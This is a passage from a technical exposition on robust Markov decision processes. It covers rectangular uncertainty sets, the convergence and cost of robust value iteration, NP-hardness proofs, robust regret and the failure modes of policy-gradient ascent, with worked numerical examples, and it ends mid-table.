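Suppose two tables of state values differ by at most $D$ in any state. For a fixed action and a fixed distribution, the backed-up values differ by at most $\gamma D$, because the probabilities sum to 1 and the discount factor multiplies every next-state value. Taking the minimum over distributions and then the maximum over actions preserves this bound, because if every value in a set changes by at most $\gamma D$, so do the set's minimum and maximum. One sweep through the states therefore multiplies the largest difference between the tables by at most $\gamma$.

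The robust Bellman equation therefore has exactly one solution $v^*$, and the error after $t$ sweeps is at most $\gamma^t$ times the initial error. The algorithm can stop when a further sweep would change no value by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, since every value is then within $\epsilon$ of the solution. The resulting policy has a worst-case return within $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the best possible. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, Grand-Clément's bound guarantees a policy within 0.01 of the optimum after at most 98 sweeps. The bound is the same for ordinary value iteration, so robustness increases the computation per sweep but not the number of sweeps needed for this guarantee.

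### What each step costs

The extra cost lies in the inner minimum. A general linear-programming solver can find it for an L1 set, but slowly. Petrik (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods on an inventory problem with 200 states and actions:

| Bellman update | General solver | Specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0.04 seconds |
| Robust, sa-rectangular | 1.1 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
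| Robust, s-rectangular | 16.7 minutes | 0.7 seconds |

The specialised methods, which Ho and colleagues published in 2018, use the structure visible in the example above. As the budget grows, nature changes only a couple of probabilities at a time, so the algorithm can sort the next states and follow the solution from one breakpoint to the next. The running time grows as $n \log n$, where $n$ is the number of states times the number of actions, while the general solver's grows at least as fast as $n^3$. For s-rectangular sets, the algorithm also searches for the best division of the budget between actions.

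Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, can also be adapted, but Petrik warns that a naive version may cycle for ever. A safe version computes the worst-case return of each policy before improving that policy, which requires solving nature's MDP every time. Ho and colleagues reduced this computation by evaluating early policies only roughly. With 288 states and an s-rectangular set, their method took 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.46 seconds for robust value iteration.

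Linear programming is less useful here than it was for uncertain rewards. An ordinary MDP can be written as a linear programme by requiring each $v(s)$ to be at least the backup of every action. In the robust version, $v(s)$ must be at least the minimum of each backup over the models. This condition holds if any one model satisfies it, so the permitted values need not form a convex region. Grand-Clément gives a linear programme for sa-rectangular sets with flat sides, but it has a block of variables for every deterministic policy. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is about $10^{60}$ blocks, so even the strongly polynomial algorithm of November 2026 does not help.

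### What the two forms guarantee

The table summarises Grand-Clément's results for closed sets when nature chooses one model for the whole run. Strong duality means the max-min value equals the min-max value, so the agent loses nothing by committing to a policy first.

| Uncertainty set | Strong duality | Is a memoryless policy optimal? | Is a deterministic policy optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | Yes | Yes | Yes |
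| s-rectangular and convex | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| s-rectangular but not convex | Not always | Not always | Not always |

In the first two rows, a single policy is also optimal for every distribution over starting states, which is not true for uncertainty sets in general.

The sa-rectangular case is the simplest because nature can choose a worst distribution for every action in advance. The agent therefore gains nothing by randomising its actions, even if the uncertainty set is not convex.

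In the s-rectangular case, nature may have to make one action better in order to make another worse, and the agent can exploit this by randomising. The proof of strong duality applies von Neumann's minimax theorem, or a generalisation of it, one state at a time. With next-state values fixed, the backup at a state is linear in the agent's probabilities and linear in nature's, so the theorem applies if the uncertainty set is convex. The return over a whole run lacks this structure because it involves products of the probabilities at different steps, but rectangularity lets the proof combine the results for each state. Strong duality also makes memory unnecessary. It provides a worst model that nature could announce in advance without raising the return the agent can achieve, and against an announced model the agent faces an ordinary MDP, where memory doesn't help.

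If $k$ independent numbers describe nature's choice in a state, the agent needs to randomise over at most $k+1$ actions there. In the three-state example, nature chooses one number, $p$, and the agent randomises over two actions.

Petrik gives an example where randomising makes a large difference. A farmer observes a pest population between 0 and 50 and can do nothing or apply one of four pesticides. The s-rectangular set in the table has an L1 budget of 0.05 for each state, shared between the actions.

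| Policy | Return under the estimated model | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the estimated model | $8,820 | −$7,961 |
| Optimal if each action has its own budget of 0.05 | $7,125 | −$27 |
| Optimal for the shared budget | $7,306 | $3,942 |

If the policy is deterministic, nature can use the whole shared budget on the one action the farmer takes in each state. The two kinds of budget are then equivalent, so no deterministic policy can guarantee more than −$27. Randomising forces nature to spread the budget across actions, which raises the worst-case return by almost $4,000. The randomised policy also does slightly better under the estimated model.

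### An irrational optimum

The exact solution of an s-rectangular problem can be an irrational number even if all the inputs are simple fractions. In Grand-Clément's example, an agent tries to move from state $s_0$ to a better state, $s_1$. Action $a_1$ succeeds with probability $p$ and $a_2$ with probability $1-p$. If an action fails, the agent stays in $s_0$ and tries again one step later. Including all later rewards, leaving by $a_1$ is worth 1 and leaving by $a_2$ is worth 2. The discount factor is 1/2, and nature can choose any $p$ from 0 to 1.

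Let $x$ be the probability that the agent takes $a_1$. If $p = 1$, only $a_1$ works, and the value of $s_0$ satisfies $v = x + (1-x)\,v/2$. If $p = 0$, only $a_2$ works, and $v = 2(1-x) + x\,v/2$. The solutions are

$$v = \frac{2x}{1+x} \;\text{ if } p = 1, \qquad v = \frac{4(1-x)}{2-x} \;\text{ if } p = 0$$

For a fixed $x$, the value never changes direction as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, so the worst case is always at one end. The first expression rises with $x$ and the second falls, so the best guarantee is where they are equal:

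$$x^2 + 2x - 2 = 0, \qquad x = \sqrt{3} - 1 \approx 0.732$$

The guaranteed return, $2 - 2/\sqrt{3}$ (about 0.845), is also irrational. A linear programme with rational inputs and a finite optimum always has a rational optimal value, so its optimum cannot equal this return. This matters little in practice, because value iteration can approximate the optimum as closely as the user wants.

### Worst cases that cannot occur together

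The main objection to rectangular sets is that they let nature combine worst cases that cannot occur together. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, consider them potentially very conservative, especially when the same underlying factors affect many states. In the example with $s_0$ and $s_1$, making the set rectangular lowers the guarantee from 0.25 to 0 by allowing $p$ to be 1 in one state and 0 in the other.

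A possible combination may still be extremely unlikely. Suppose a run passes through ten different states and in each has an estimated probability of 0.9, with a lower limit of 0.7, of earning a reward of 1. Without discounting, the expected return is 9 under the estimates and 7 in the rectangular worst case. If the ten estimates come from independent data and each true probability has a 2.5% chance of being below its lower limit, the chance that all ten are below is about $10^{-16}$.

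Goyal and Grand-Clement's remedy is to build the transition probabilities from a small number of shared factors:

$$P(s,a,s') = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i(s,a)\, w_i(s')$$

Each factor $w_i$ is a probability distribution over next states. The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known, non-negative and sum to 1, while nature chooses each $w_i$ from its own set. In a medical model, the factors could be a few typical courses of a disease, which different patients follow to different degrees. If nature makes one course worse, it becomes worse for every patient who follows it. Goyal and Grand-Clement prove strong duality for these sets, show that a deterministic memoryless policy is optimal, and compute it with a form of robust value iteration.

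In the paper's two numerical examples, the factor-based policy had a better return than the policy based on an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the estimated model. The factor-based set is less pessimistic because it allows fewer transition probabilities at each state than the s-rectangular set in the comparison, not because it prevents worst cases from being combined across states. The reward in the paper's model depends only on the state and action, so the worst choice of $w_i$ is the one with the lowest average next-state value, and this choice is the same for every state and action. Choosing the factors again for each state would therefore not lower the return further. If the reward also depends on the next state, different states may have different worst factors, and the computation may no longer be easy.

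Another remedy is to limit how many states may deviate from the estimates. Mannor and colleagues studied such limits under the name k-rectangularity. If at most two of the ten states above can deviate, the worst-case return is 8.6 instead of 7. Petrik notes that most extensions of rectangularity work by adding information to the state, which here would be the number of deviations still allowed. The limit makes sense if the errors in different states are independent. If one faulty sensor affected all ten estimates, the limit would rule out errors in all ten states at once, which is the case the designer should worry about.

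Grand-Clément proves that a closed convex uncertainty set must be s-rectangular if the recursion is to give the correct answer for every reward function, distribution of starting states and discount factor. A less pessimistic set can therefore keep the state-by-state method only if the designer restricts the rewards or adds information to the state.

### Choosing once and choosing anew

So far nature has chosen one model for the whole run. It could instead choose new transition probabilities at every step, for example to represent drifting conditions. For sa-rectangular sets and convex s-rectangular sets, this doesn't change the optimal worst-case return, because nature already has an optimal plan that makes one fixed choice for each state. The designer can therefore use robust value iteration without deciding whether the transition probabilities are fixed or change over time.

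Grand-Clément proved that an optimal policy needs neither memory nor randomisation for sa-rectangular sets if nature's choice is fixed, although Petrik's 2019 summary lists both as necessary even in this case.

For other sets, it matters what nature knows when it chooses. Grand-Clément distinguishes three cases:

- If nature chooses after seeing the current state and action, the problem is equivalent to one with the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains the original set. In the three-state example with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.8, the agent can guarantee reaching G with a probability of only 0.3 on each visit.
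- If nature sees the state but not the action, the smallest s-rectangular set takes its place, and the guarantee in the same example is 0.5.
- If nature has to choose before it sees the state, the links between states remain. In the example with $s_0$ and $s_1$, the agent can still guarantee 0.25, because nature must fix $p$ before the coin decides where the run starts.

A rectangular set can therefore be realistic. If a real opponent or a changing environment can respond to the current state, the worst cases in different states can occur in the same run.

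Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, considered 36 combinations of assumptions about the set, the agent and nature, and worked out which ones ensure that the robust Bellman equation gives the correct value. The equation is always correct for sa-rectangular sets, and also for convex s-rectangular sets if the agent may randomise. The failures occur when the agent can adapt its actions over time more freely than nature can adapt the model. Wang and colleagues attribute them to the agent's ability to learn about a choice that nature cannot change later.

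One of these failures can occur even if the agent tracks only the time step and remembers no past events. Suppose the agent in the three-state example may not randomise and $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The robust Bellman equation for deterministic actions gives a value of 0, because nature can make either action lead to B. But if $p$ is fixed for the whole run, an agent that alternates between $a_1$ and $a_2$ cannot be wrong every time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it guarantees a return of about 2.12. If nature can choose a new $p$ at every visit, the guaranteed return is 0 again.

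Wang and colleagues recommend assuming a fixed model when the real environment is an MDP with unknown transition probabilities. If hidden variables influence what happens, the transition probabilities may seem to the agent to depend on the past, so it is safer to assume that nature can react to the history. For a fixed model from a non-convex s-rectangular set, they propose a policy that learns the model during the run and prove that this policy becomes close to optimal as the discount factor approaches 1.

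## How hard the general problem is to compute

Robust value iteration gives the right answer for rectangular sets. For sets that link the transition probabilities of different states, it can give a value that is too low. No efficient general method is known for these sets, and probably none exists, because it is NP-hard both to compute the worst-case return of a fixed policy and to find the policy whose worst-case return is highest.

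### What NP-hardness means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. The ordinary planning problem can be solved in polynomial time because it is a linear programme.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The Hamiltonian cycle problem, for example, asks whether a network of one-way streets allows a round trip that visits every place exactly once. Checking a given tour is easy, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly on every network. A round trip of just 20 places can visit them in about $10^{17}$ different orders.

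A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The usual proof is a reduction, a fast algorithm that turns each instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one with the same answer. A fast algorithm for the new problem would then give a fast algorithm for the known one.

NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if P and NP are different classes. Most researchers believe they are, but the question was still open in early December 2026. NP-hardness also concerns the hardest instances, so an algorithm may still be fast on many instances that arise in practice.

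### Evaluating a fixed policy

Policy evaluation becomes a yes-or-no problem if we ask whether the worst-case return of a given policy is at most some number $c$. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that this problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets. Grand-Clément gives a short proof by reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, adapted from one by Goh and colleagues.

The reduction turns each of the $n$ places into a state with only one action, so the agent has nothing to decide. The run begins in state $s_0$, which gives a reward of 1 on every visit, including the first. No other state gives a reward. Nature chooses the transition probabilities under two conditions:

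- A transition can have a positive probability only if there is a street for it.
- For each state, the probabilities of entering it from all the states must add up to 1, as the probabilities of leaving it do.

The second condition links the states. Without it, the set would be rectangular and evaluating a policy would be easy. Evaluation is hard here even though the set is a convex polyhedron.

Nature keeps the return low by delaying each visit to $s_0$. If $\tau$ is the random number of steps until the next visit, the return $J$ satisfies $J = 1 + \mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]\,J$, so

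$$J = \frac{1}{1 - \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]}$$

Nature can't delay the visits indefinitely. The second condition makes the process spend equal time, in the long run, in all the states it can reach from $s_0$. If there are $m$ of these, it returns every $m$ steps on average, and $m$ is at most $n$. Irregular visits don't help nature either. With four places and $\gamma = 0.9$, a visit exactly every four steps gives a return of 2.908. If the gap is two or six steps with equal probability, the average gap is still four, but the return rises to 3.037. In general,

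$$\min_P J \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}}$$

If the network has a round trip through every place, nature can reach this bound by following it with certainty. The converse also holds, even though nature may randomise. To reach the bound, the process must return to $s_0$ after exactly $n$ steps every time. By a theorem of Birkhoff, any table of probabilities that meets the second condition is a weighted average of simpler tables, each of which gives every state one successor and never gives two states the same one. Each simpler table therefore consists of separate loops. If the loop through $s_0$ were shorter than $n$ in any of them, the process would sometimes follow it and return early. The loop must therefore contain all $n$ places, so it is the required round trip.

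The worst-case return therefore equals the bound exactly when a round trip exists. No round trip exists if, for example, the four places form two pairs with streets only within each pair. The process is then back at $s_0$ every second step, and the return is 5.263.

Finding the best policy in this example is trivial, because there is only one. But if the agent could decline to enter the network and take a fixed reward slightly above the bound instead, it would have to know whether a round trip exists to choose correctly. The difficulty of evaluation can therefore carry over to optimisation.

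### Two models are enough

If the uncertainty set is a short list of models, evaluating a policy is easy. The designer solves one system of linear equations per model to find the policy's expected return under each, then takes the lowest. But Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard even with only two models. Earlier proofs needed a number of models that could grow with the problem.

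Li's first reduction starts from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. The paper uses costs, which are negative rewards, so the worst case is the highest cost. The run has one stage for each number, and at each stage the agent chooses action 0 or action 1. Under model 1, action 0 has a cost equal to that stage's number and action 1 has zero cost. Under model 2, these costs are swapped.

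A deterministic policy therefore splits the numbers into two groups. Its loss is the sum of one group under model 1 and the sum of the other under model 2, so its worst-case loss is the larger sum. The table shows four of the sixteen policies for the numbers 3, 1, 2 and 2.

| Numbers for which the agent takes action 0 | Cost under model 1 | Cost under model 2 | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
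| All four | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 and one 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The two costs always add up to 8, so no policy has a worst-case cost below 4, and a policy achieves 4 only if it splits the numbers evenly. The numbers 3, 1 and 1 add up to 5 and have no even split. The best policy puts the 3 on one side and both 1s on the other, so its worst-case cost is 3 instead of 2.5. Anyone who can find the best deterministic policy can therefore solve the partition problem. With 100 numbers, there are about $10^{30}$ deterministic policies.

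This construction does not work for randomised policies, because an agent that tosses a fair coin at every stage has an expected cost of half the total under both models, whatever the numbers are. Li therefore needed a second construction to extend the result to these policies.

In the second construction, each round has two states, A and B, where the agent chooses left or right. Under model 1, left at A leads to B, which costs $w$, the number for that round, while right at A ends the round at no cost. Left at B then adds a further cost of 1, and right at B ends the round. Model 2 swaps left and right in both states. If the agent goes left with probability $a$ at A and $b$ at B, the expected costs of the round are

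$$a\,(w+b) \;\text{ under model 1}, \qquad (1-a)\,(w+1-b) \;\text{ under model 2}$$

Their sum is $w + ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. The last two terms are a penalty that is zero only if the agent always goes left at A and right at B, or the reverse. The worst-case cost can therefore equal half the total only if the policy is deterministic and splits the numbers evenly.

For 3, 1 and 1, tossing a coin in every state now has a worst-case cost of 3.25. The agent can do better by randomising only in the first round. If it goes left at A with probability 6/7 in that round, always goes right at B, and incurs both 1s under model 2, its worst-case cost is about 2.57. Randomising still improves on 3, but it can't reach 2.5, and the reduction only requires that 2.5 be unreachable.

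These proofs are about policies without memory. In both constructions, the first transition shows which model applies, and an agent that remembered it could avoid all later costs. With the numbers 3, 1, 2 and 2 in the first construction, its total cost would be at most 3. Li excludes policies with memory because storing one can take space that grows exponentially with the length of the run. If the transitions were noisy, an agent with memory would face the hidden-model problem described earlier, which is intractable for a different reason.

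The partition problem is also hard only when the numbers have many digits. If 100 numbers are all below 1,000, they have fewer than 100,000 possible sums, and a program can keep a list of the ones it can reach. For larger numbers, rounding quickly gives a nearly even split. Li's result therefore leaves open whether a nearly optimal policy is easy to find.

Making the set rectangular removes the hardness but changes the problem, because nature could then switch between the models from stage to stage. The deterministic policy with a worst-case cost of 4 would then have a worst-case cost of 8.

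### Settling for a nearly optimal policy

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, proved that even a rough approximation can be NP-hard. They consider memoryless policies, a finite list of models and known costs between 0 and 1 per step. For any fixed discount factor between 0 and 1, finding a policy whose worst-case cost is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible is NP-hard if

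$$\epsilon < \frac{\gamma^3}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, total costs range from 0 to 10 and the limit is about 3.6. An algorithm that always came within 3.6 of the optimum would therefore solve an NP-hard problem. This theorem allows any finite number of models, so it does not replace Li's result, which already holds with two models but concerns the exact optimum.

The reduction starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether one assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three conditions, such as "$x$ is true" or "$y$ is false", and is satisfied if at least one of them holds.

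A satisfiability problem with three variables per clause can be encoded as a list of models. Let each variable be a state in which the agent chooses true or false, and let each clause be a model. Under a clause's model, the run visits the clause's three variables in turn and moves to a safe state as soon as one of the agent's choices satisfies the clause. If none does, the agent incurs a cost of 1 at every later step. A deterministic policy without memory makes the same choice for a variable in every model, so it is an assignment, and its worst-case cost is zero exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause. But a policy that chooses true or false with equal probability fails each clause with a probability of only 1/8, so this encoding can show only that it is hard to approximate the optimum to within a small error. Kitamura and colleagues' theorem shows that approximation is hard even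 when much larger errors are allowed.

Their second result combines two ingredients that are easy on their own, a finite list of cost functions and a finite sa-rectangular set of models. With both together, finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum is NP-hard if

$$\epsilon < \frac{\gamma^2}{2(2-\gamma)}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the limit is about 0.37, so this theorem rules out only errors below 4% of the range of costs.

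A policy may have to respect several limits at once. For example, a designer might require a robot's expected energy use and expected wear to stay below fixed amounts under every model in the set. Each limit has its own cost function, and the worst model for one may not be the worst for another. Kitamura and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any policy meets all the limits is NP-hard.

In both settings, a computer can evaluate a given policy in polynomial time. The hardness must therefore come from the search for a policy.

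### Robust regret

Worst-case regret, or robust regret, is the largest shortfall in expected return, across all the models, between a policy and the best policy for each model. It is harder to compute than worst-case return. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) showed that it remains hard to compute even for sa-rectangular sets.

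| Task, for an sa-rectangular set | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a given policy | Polynomial time | coNP-hard |
| Find the best memoryless policy | Efficient to any desired accuracy | NP-hard and coNP-hard |

A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers are easy to check. If P and NP differ, no coNP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

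Regret is harder to compute because it compares two policies under the same model. If both policies use the same uncertain transition, changing its probability affects both returns, so nature's best choice depends on both effects. If they share no uncertain transition, nature can choose the probabilities for each policy separately, and comparing the policies takes only polynomial time.

In one of Engelen and colleagues' examples, an uncertain action leads to state $c$ with probability $x$ and to a good state, worth 2, otherwise. Both policies take this action. From $c$, policy 1 returns to the start and tries again, while policy 2 gives up and earns nothing more. With a discount factor of 1/2, policy 1 earns $(1-x)/(1-x/4)$ and policy 2 earns $1-x$, so policy 2 falls short by

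$$\frac{x(1-x)}{4-x}$$

The shortfall is zero at $x = 0$, where neither policy ever reaches $c$, and at $x = 1$, where neither ever reaches the good state. It is largest at $x = 4 - 2\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.536, where it equals $7 - 4\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.072. A single policy's worst-case return can be found by checking the ends of the interval, but finding the largest shortfall requires searching inside it, and the answer is irrational.

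Comparing two policies is hard even when their runs never revisit an uncertain transition. Engelen and colleagues show this by reducing a satisfiability problem to such a comparison. Each appearance of a variable in the formula gets its own uncertain transitions, which nature sets independently, so nature could make a variable true in one clause and false in another. The first policy tests whether every clause is satisfied, and the second picks a variable at random and tests whether all its copies agree. The difference between the two returns reaches its maximum only if both tests are certain to succeed, which requires a consistent assignment that satisfies the formula. The comparison therefore links nature's choices in different states, even though the rectangular set lets nature make each choice independently.

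Engelen and colleagues studied regret because they wanted to prepare several policies in advance and select among them once the system is running. In their example, an actuator has an unknown slip $p$ between 0 and 1, and a policy with calibration $c$ succeeds with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. The best single calibration, 1/2, has a worst-case regret of 1/4. If the system always selects the best calibration available, the worst-case regret falls to 1/16 with three calibrations and 1/64 with five.

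Checking such a guarantee for a given collection of policies is harder still. It is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial conditions holds for all real values of its variables, even if the set is sa-rectangular and every policy is deterministic. These problems can be solved with polynomial memory, but the known methods may take exponential time.

### The dispute over shared factors

Results appear to conflict on whether uncertainty sets built from shared factors, also called r-rectangular sets, are tractable. Goyal and Grand-Clément, who proposed these sets to reduce excessive pessimism, found them tractable, and Kitamura and colleagues also treat them as tractable. But Grand-Clément's notes of November 2026 prove that policy evaluation is NP-hard for these sets even with only one factor.

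Both statements are correct, because they make different assumptions about the reward.

| Result | Factors | Reward or cost depends on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and Grand-Clement | Any number, chosen independently from compact convex sets | State and action | Evaluation and optimisation are efficient |
| Kitamura and colleagues | Any number, chosen independently | State and action | Finding a nearly optimal policy is efficient |
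| Grand-Clément | One, from a convex set with flat sides | State, action and next state | Evaluation is NP-hard in general |

The independence of the factors also matters, because Goyal and Grand-Clement show that any uncertainty set can be written with factors if nature's choices for different factors may depend on each other. Without independence, the factor model would therefore include every case of the general problem.

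Grand-Clément's proof, which the notes credit to ChatGPT, starts from the clique problem. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all neighbours of one another, and finding the size of the largest one is NP-hard. Each point becomes a state, and again there is only one action. Nature chooses a single distribution $p$ over the points, and the process draws its next point from $p$ at every step, whatever its current point. A move between neighbours gives no reward, and any other move, including staying at the same point, gives a reward of 1.

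Nature therefore minimises the return by making successive points as likely as possible to be neighbours. If it spreads $p$ evenly over a clique of $k$ points, the next point is a neighbour unless it repeats the current one, which happens with probability $1/k$. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, no distribution gives a lower expected reward than an even spread over the largest clique. With a discount factor of 1/2 and no reward for the first move, the discount weights add up to 1, so the worst-case return is exactly $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the largest clique.

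For example, suppose three of four points are neighbours of one another and the fourth is a neighbour of only one of them. Spreading $p$ evenly over all four points gives a return of 1/2, while spreading it evenly over the three gives 1/3. Computing the worst-case return therefore gives the size of the largest clique.

If the reward depends only on the state and action, one choice of $p$ is the worst in every state, which is why Goyal and Grand-Clément's method works. Grand-Clément proves that every memoryless policy then has the same worst-case return over the original set as over the smallest sa-rectangular set containing it. In the clique problem, however, a good move for nature from one point may be a bad one from another, and nature must use the same $p$ at all of them.

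The distinction makes no difference in an ordinary MDP, where one can replace the reward for each transition by its average over next states. In a robust MDP that average depends on the model, so nature's choice affects the rewards as well as the transitions. The replacement still works for a convex s-rectangular set with known rewards, but not for shared factors. Including the previous state in the current state doesn't help either, because although the reward would then depend only on the enlarged state, the process would need a separate factor for each original state, and nature would have to choose all these factors to match.

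Rewards that depend on the next state can also make memory useful. In Grand-Clément's example with one factor, two states and two actions, the best memoryless policy guarantees an expected return of −3.33 at $\gamma = 0.9$. A policy that uses an early transition to guess which state is more likely guarantees −2.66.

The clique argument also applies to some s-rectangular sets if the rewards are uncertain. Suppose nature chooses both a distribution over next states and the rewards for reaching them, and the permitted rewards depend on the distribution. The expected reward is then a product of two things that nature controls, and Grand-Clément proves that evaluation is NP-hard even if the uncertainty affects only the first step. The problem is tractable if the rewards do not depend on the next state and the set is convex.

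## Why gradient ascent can stop at a bad policy

Robust value iteration needs a rectangular set and a table with an entry for every state, but gradient ascent needs neither. It starts from any policy and repeatedly changes the action probabilities slightly in the direction that raises the objective fastest. In an ordinary MDP, this leads to an optimal policy if every state is a possible starting state. For worst-case return, this condition does not guarantee an optimal policy, even with only three states and two models, although several papers claimed that it does.

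### The gradient for a known model

Let $d(s)$ be a policy's occupancy of state $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following the policy afterwards. By the policy gradient theorem, the expected return $J$ changes with the action probabilities at the rate

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi(a \mid s)} = d(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

Because the action probabilities in a state must sum to 1, only the differences in $Q$ between actions matter. In the earlier example with the good state G and the bad state B, suppose $p = 0.8$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent always takes $a_1$. The start state has an occupancy of 5.26, and $Q$ is 3.79 for $a_1$ and 3.25 for $a_2$. Moving 0.01 of probability from $a_1$ to $a_2$ therefore lowers the expected return by $0.01 \times 5.26 \times 0.54$, or about 0.028.

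Expected return is not a concave function of the policy. In the example with two routes to a good state, the policy halfway between two good policies was worse than both. Hill-climbing on such a function can stop at a local peak that is far below the highest one. Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2021 that this does not happen in an ordinary MDP if every state has a positive starting probability. For every policy $\pi$ and an optimal policy $\pi^*$,

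$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;\le\; D \,\max_{\pi'} \sum_{s,a} \big(\pi'(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\, d(s)\,Q(s,a), \qquad D = \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\min_s p_0(s)}$$

The maximum on the right is the largest improvement that the gradient at $\pi$ predicts for a move to any other policy. If it is zero, $\pi$ is a stationary point, meaning no permitted direction slopes upward. The left side must then also be zero, so $\pi$ is optimal. This property is called gradient dominance.

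The proof starts from an exact formula for the difference between the two returns:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \sum_s d^*(s) \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s)\,\big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ from state $s$, and $d^*$ is the occupancy under the optimal policy. If $\pi$ is not optimal, some action in some state has a $Q$ above $V$. The gradient contains the same advantages but weights them by $d$, the occupancy under the current policy. For every state $s$, $d^*(s)$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $d(s)$ is at least the starting probability of $s$, so the two weights differ by a factor of at most $D$.

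Gradient ascent can miss an improvement if some states are never starting states. Suppose a run always begins in a hall, where the agent can leave with nothing or enter a room. In the room it can take a prize of 10 or ignore it. If the current policy leaves at once and would ignore the prize, entering the room is worth 0 and the agent never visits it. The gradient is then zero, although a much better policy exists. If 1% of runs began in the room, gradient ascent would raise the probability of taking the prize, which would make entering the room worthwhile.

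### What the minimum does to the gradient

The worst-case return of a policy is

$$\Phi(\pi) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi,P)$$

By Danskin's theorem, if a single model $P^*$ is the worst for $\pi$, the gradient of the worst-case return $\Phi$ at $\pi$ is the gradient of $J(\pi,P^*)$ with $P^*$ held fixed. A small change in the policy may change the worst model slightly, but this has no first-order effect on $\Phi$, because $P^*$ already minimises the return.

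At a tie, $\Phi$ can have a kink. For example, in the earlier mixture of policies A and B, the worst-case return rises with slope 70 until the probability $x$ of playing A reaches $2/7$, where the two models tie, and then falls with slope −70. At the kink, Danskin's theorem gives a set of subgradients instead of a single gradient. The set contains the gradient of the return under each tied model and every weighted average of these gradients, so here it contains every number from −70 to 70.

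Since this set includes zero, $x = 2/7$ is a stationary point, although neither model's return has zero slope there. It is also the best mixture, because the minimum of two straight lines is concave. In an MDP, however, the return under each model is a curved function of the policy, and the gradients of two models with equal returns can cancel at a policy that is far from optimal.

### Projected subgradient ascent

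The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Find a worst model for the current policy. This is the inner problem, and the algorithm has to solve it at every update.
2. Compute $d(s)\,Q(s,a)$ under that model.
3. Add $\eta$ times this gradient to the table of action probabilities, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. Project the result, which means replacing it with the nearest table whose entries are valid probabilities.

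The first step is usually manageable for a short list of models or an s-rectangular set, but NP-hard in general. In *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022) reduced the computation by solving the inner problem only roughly at first. Each update of their "double-loop" algorithm multiplies the permitted error by $\gamma$ or less, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ it falls below a hundredth of its original size within 44 updates.

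Because of the kinks, the size of the gradient is a poor measure of progress. In the example with A and B it is 70 however close $x$ is to the optimum. Researchers therefore use a smoothed objective, the Moreau envelope:

$$M(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \big\{ \Phi(\pi') - \rho\,\lVert \pi - \pi' \rVert^2 \big\}$$

The envelope's value at a policy $\pi$ is the highest worst-case return any policy achieves after subtracting a penalty for its distance from $\pi$. If the envelope's gradient is small at $\pi$, then $\pi$ is close to a policy that is nearly a stationary point. With $T$ updates and a step size of $1/\sqrt{T}$, the smallest envelope gradient across those updates shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/4}$. This guarantee holds for any compact uncertainty set, but it is useful only if stationary points are good policies.

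### A trap with three states and two models

Kitamura and colleagues constructed an example in which one of them is not. The agent moves between states $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_+$ with actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, and nothing is random except the starting state. Each time it leaves $s_+$ it incurs a cost of 1. Lower numbers are therefore better here, and the algorithm moves downhill. The two models are mirror images:

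| State and action | Next state under model 1 | Next state under model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$, $a_1$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
| $s_1$, $a_2$ | $s_+$ | $s_1$ |
| $s_2$, $a_1$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
| $s_2$, $a_2$ | $s_2$ | $s_+$ |
| $s_+$, either action | $s_2$ | $s_1$ |

The run starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with probability 0.45 each and in $s_+$ with probability 0.1, so every policy has an expected cost of at least 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the four deterministic policies have these costs:

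| Action in $s_1$ | Action in $s_2$ | Cost under model 1 | Cost under model 2 | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $a_1$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $a_1$ | $a_2$ | 0.1 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
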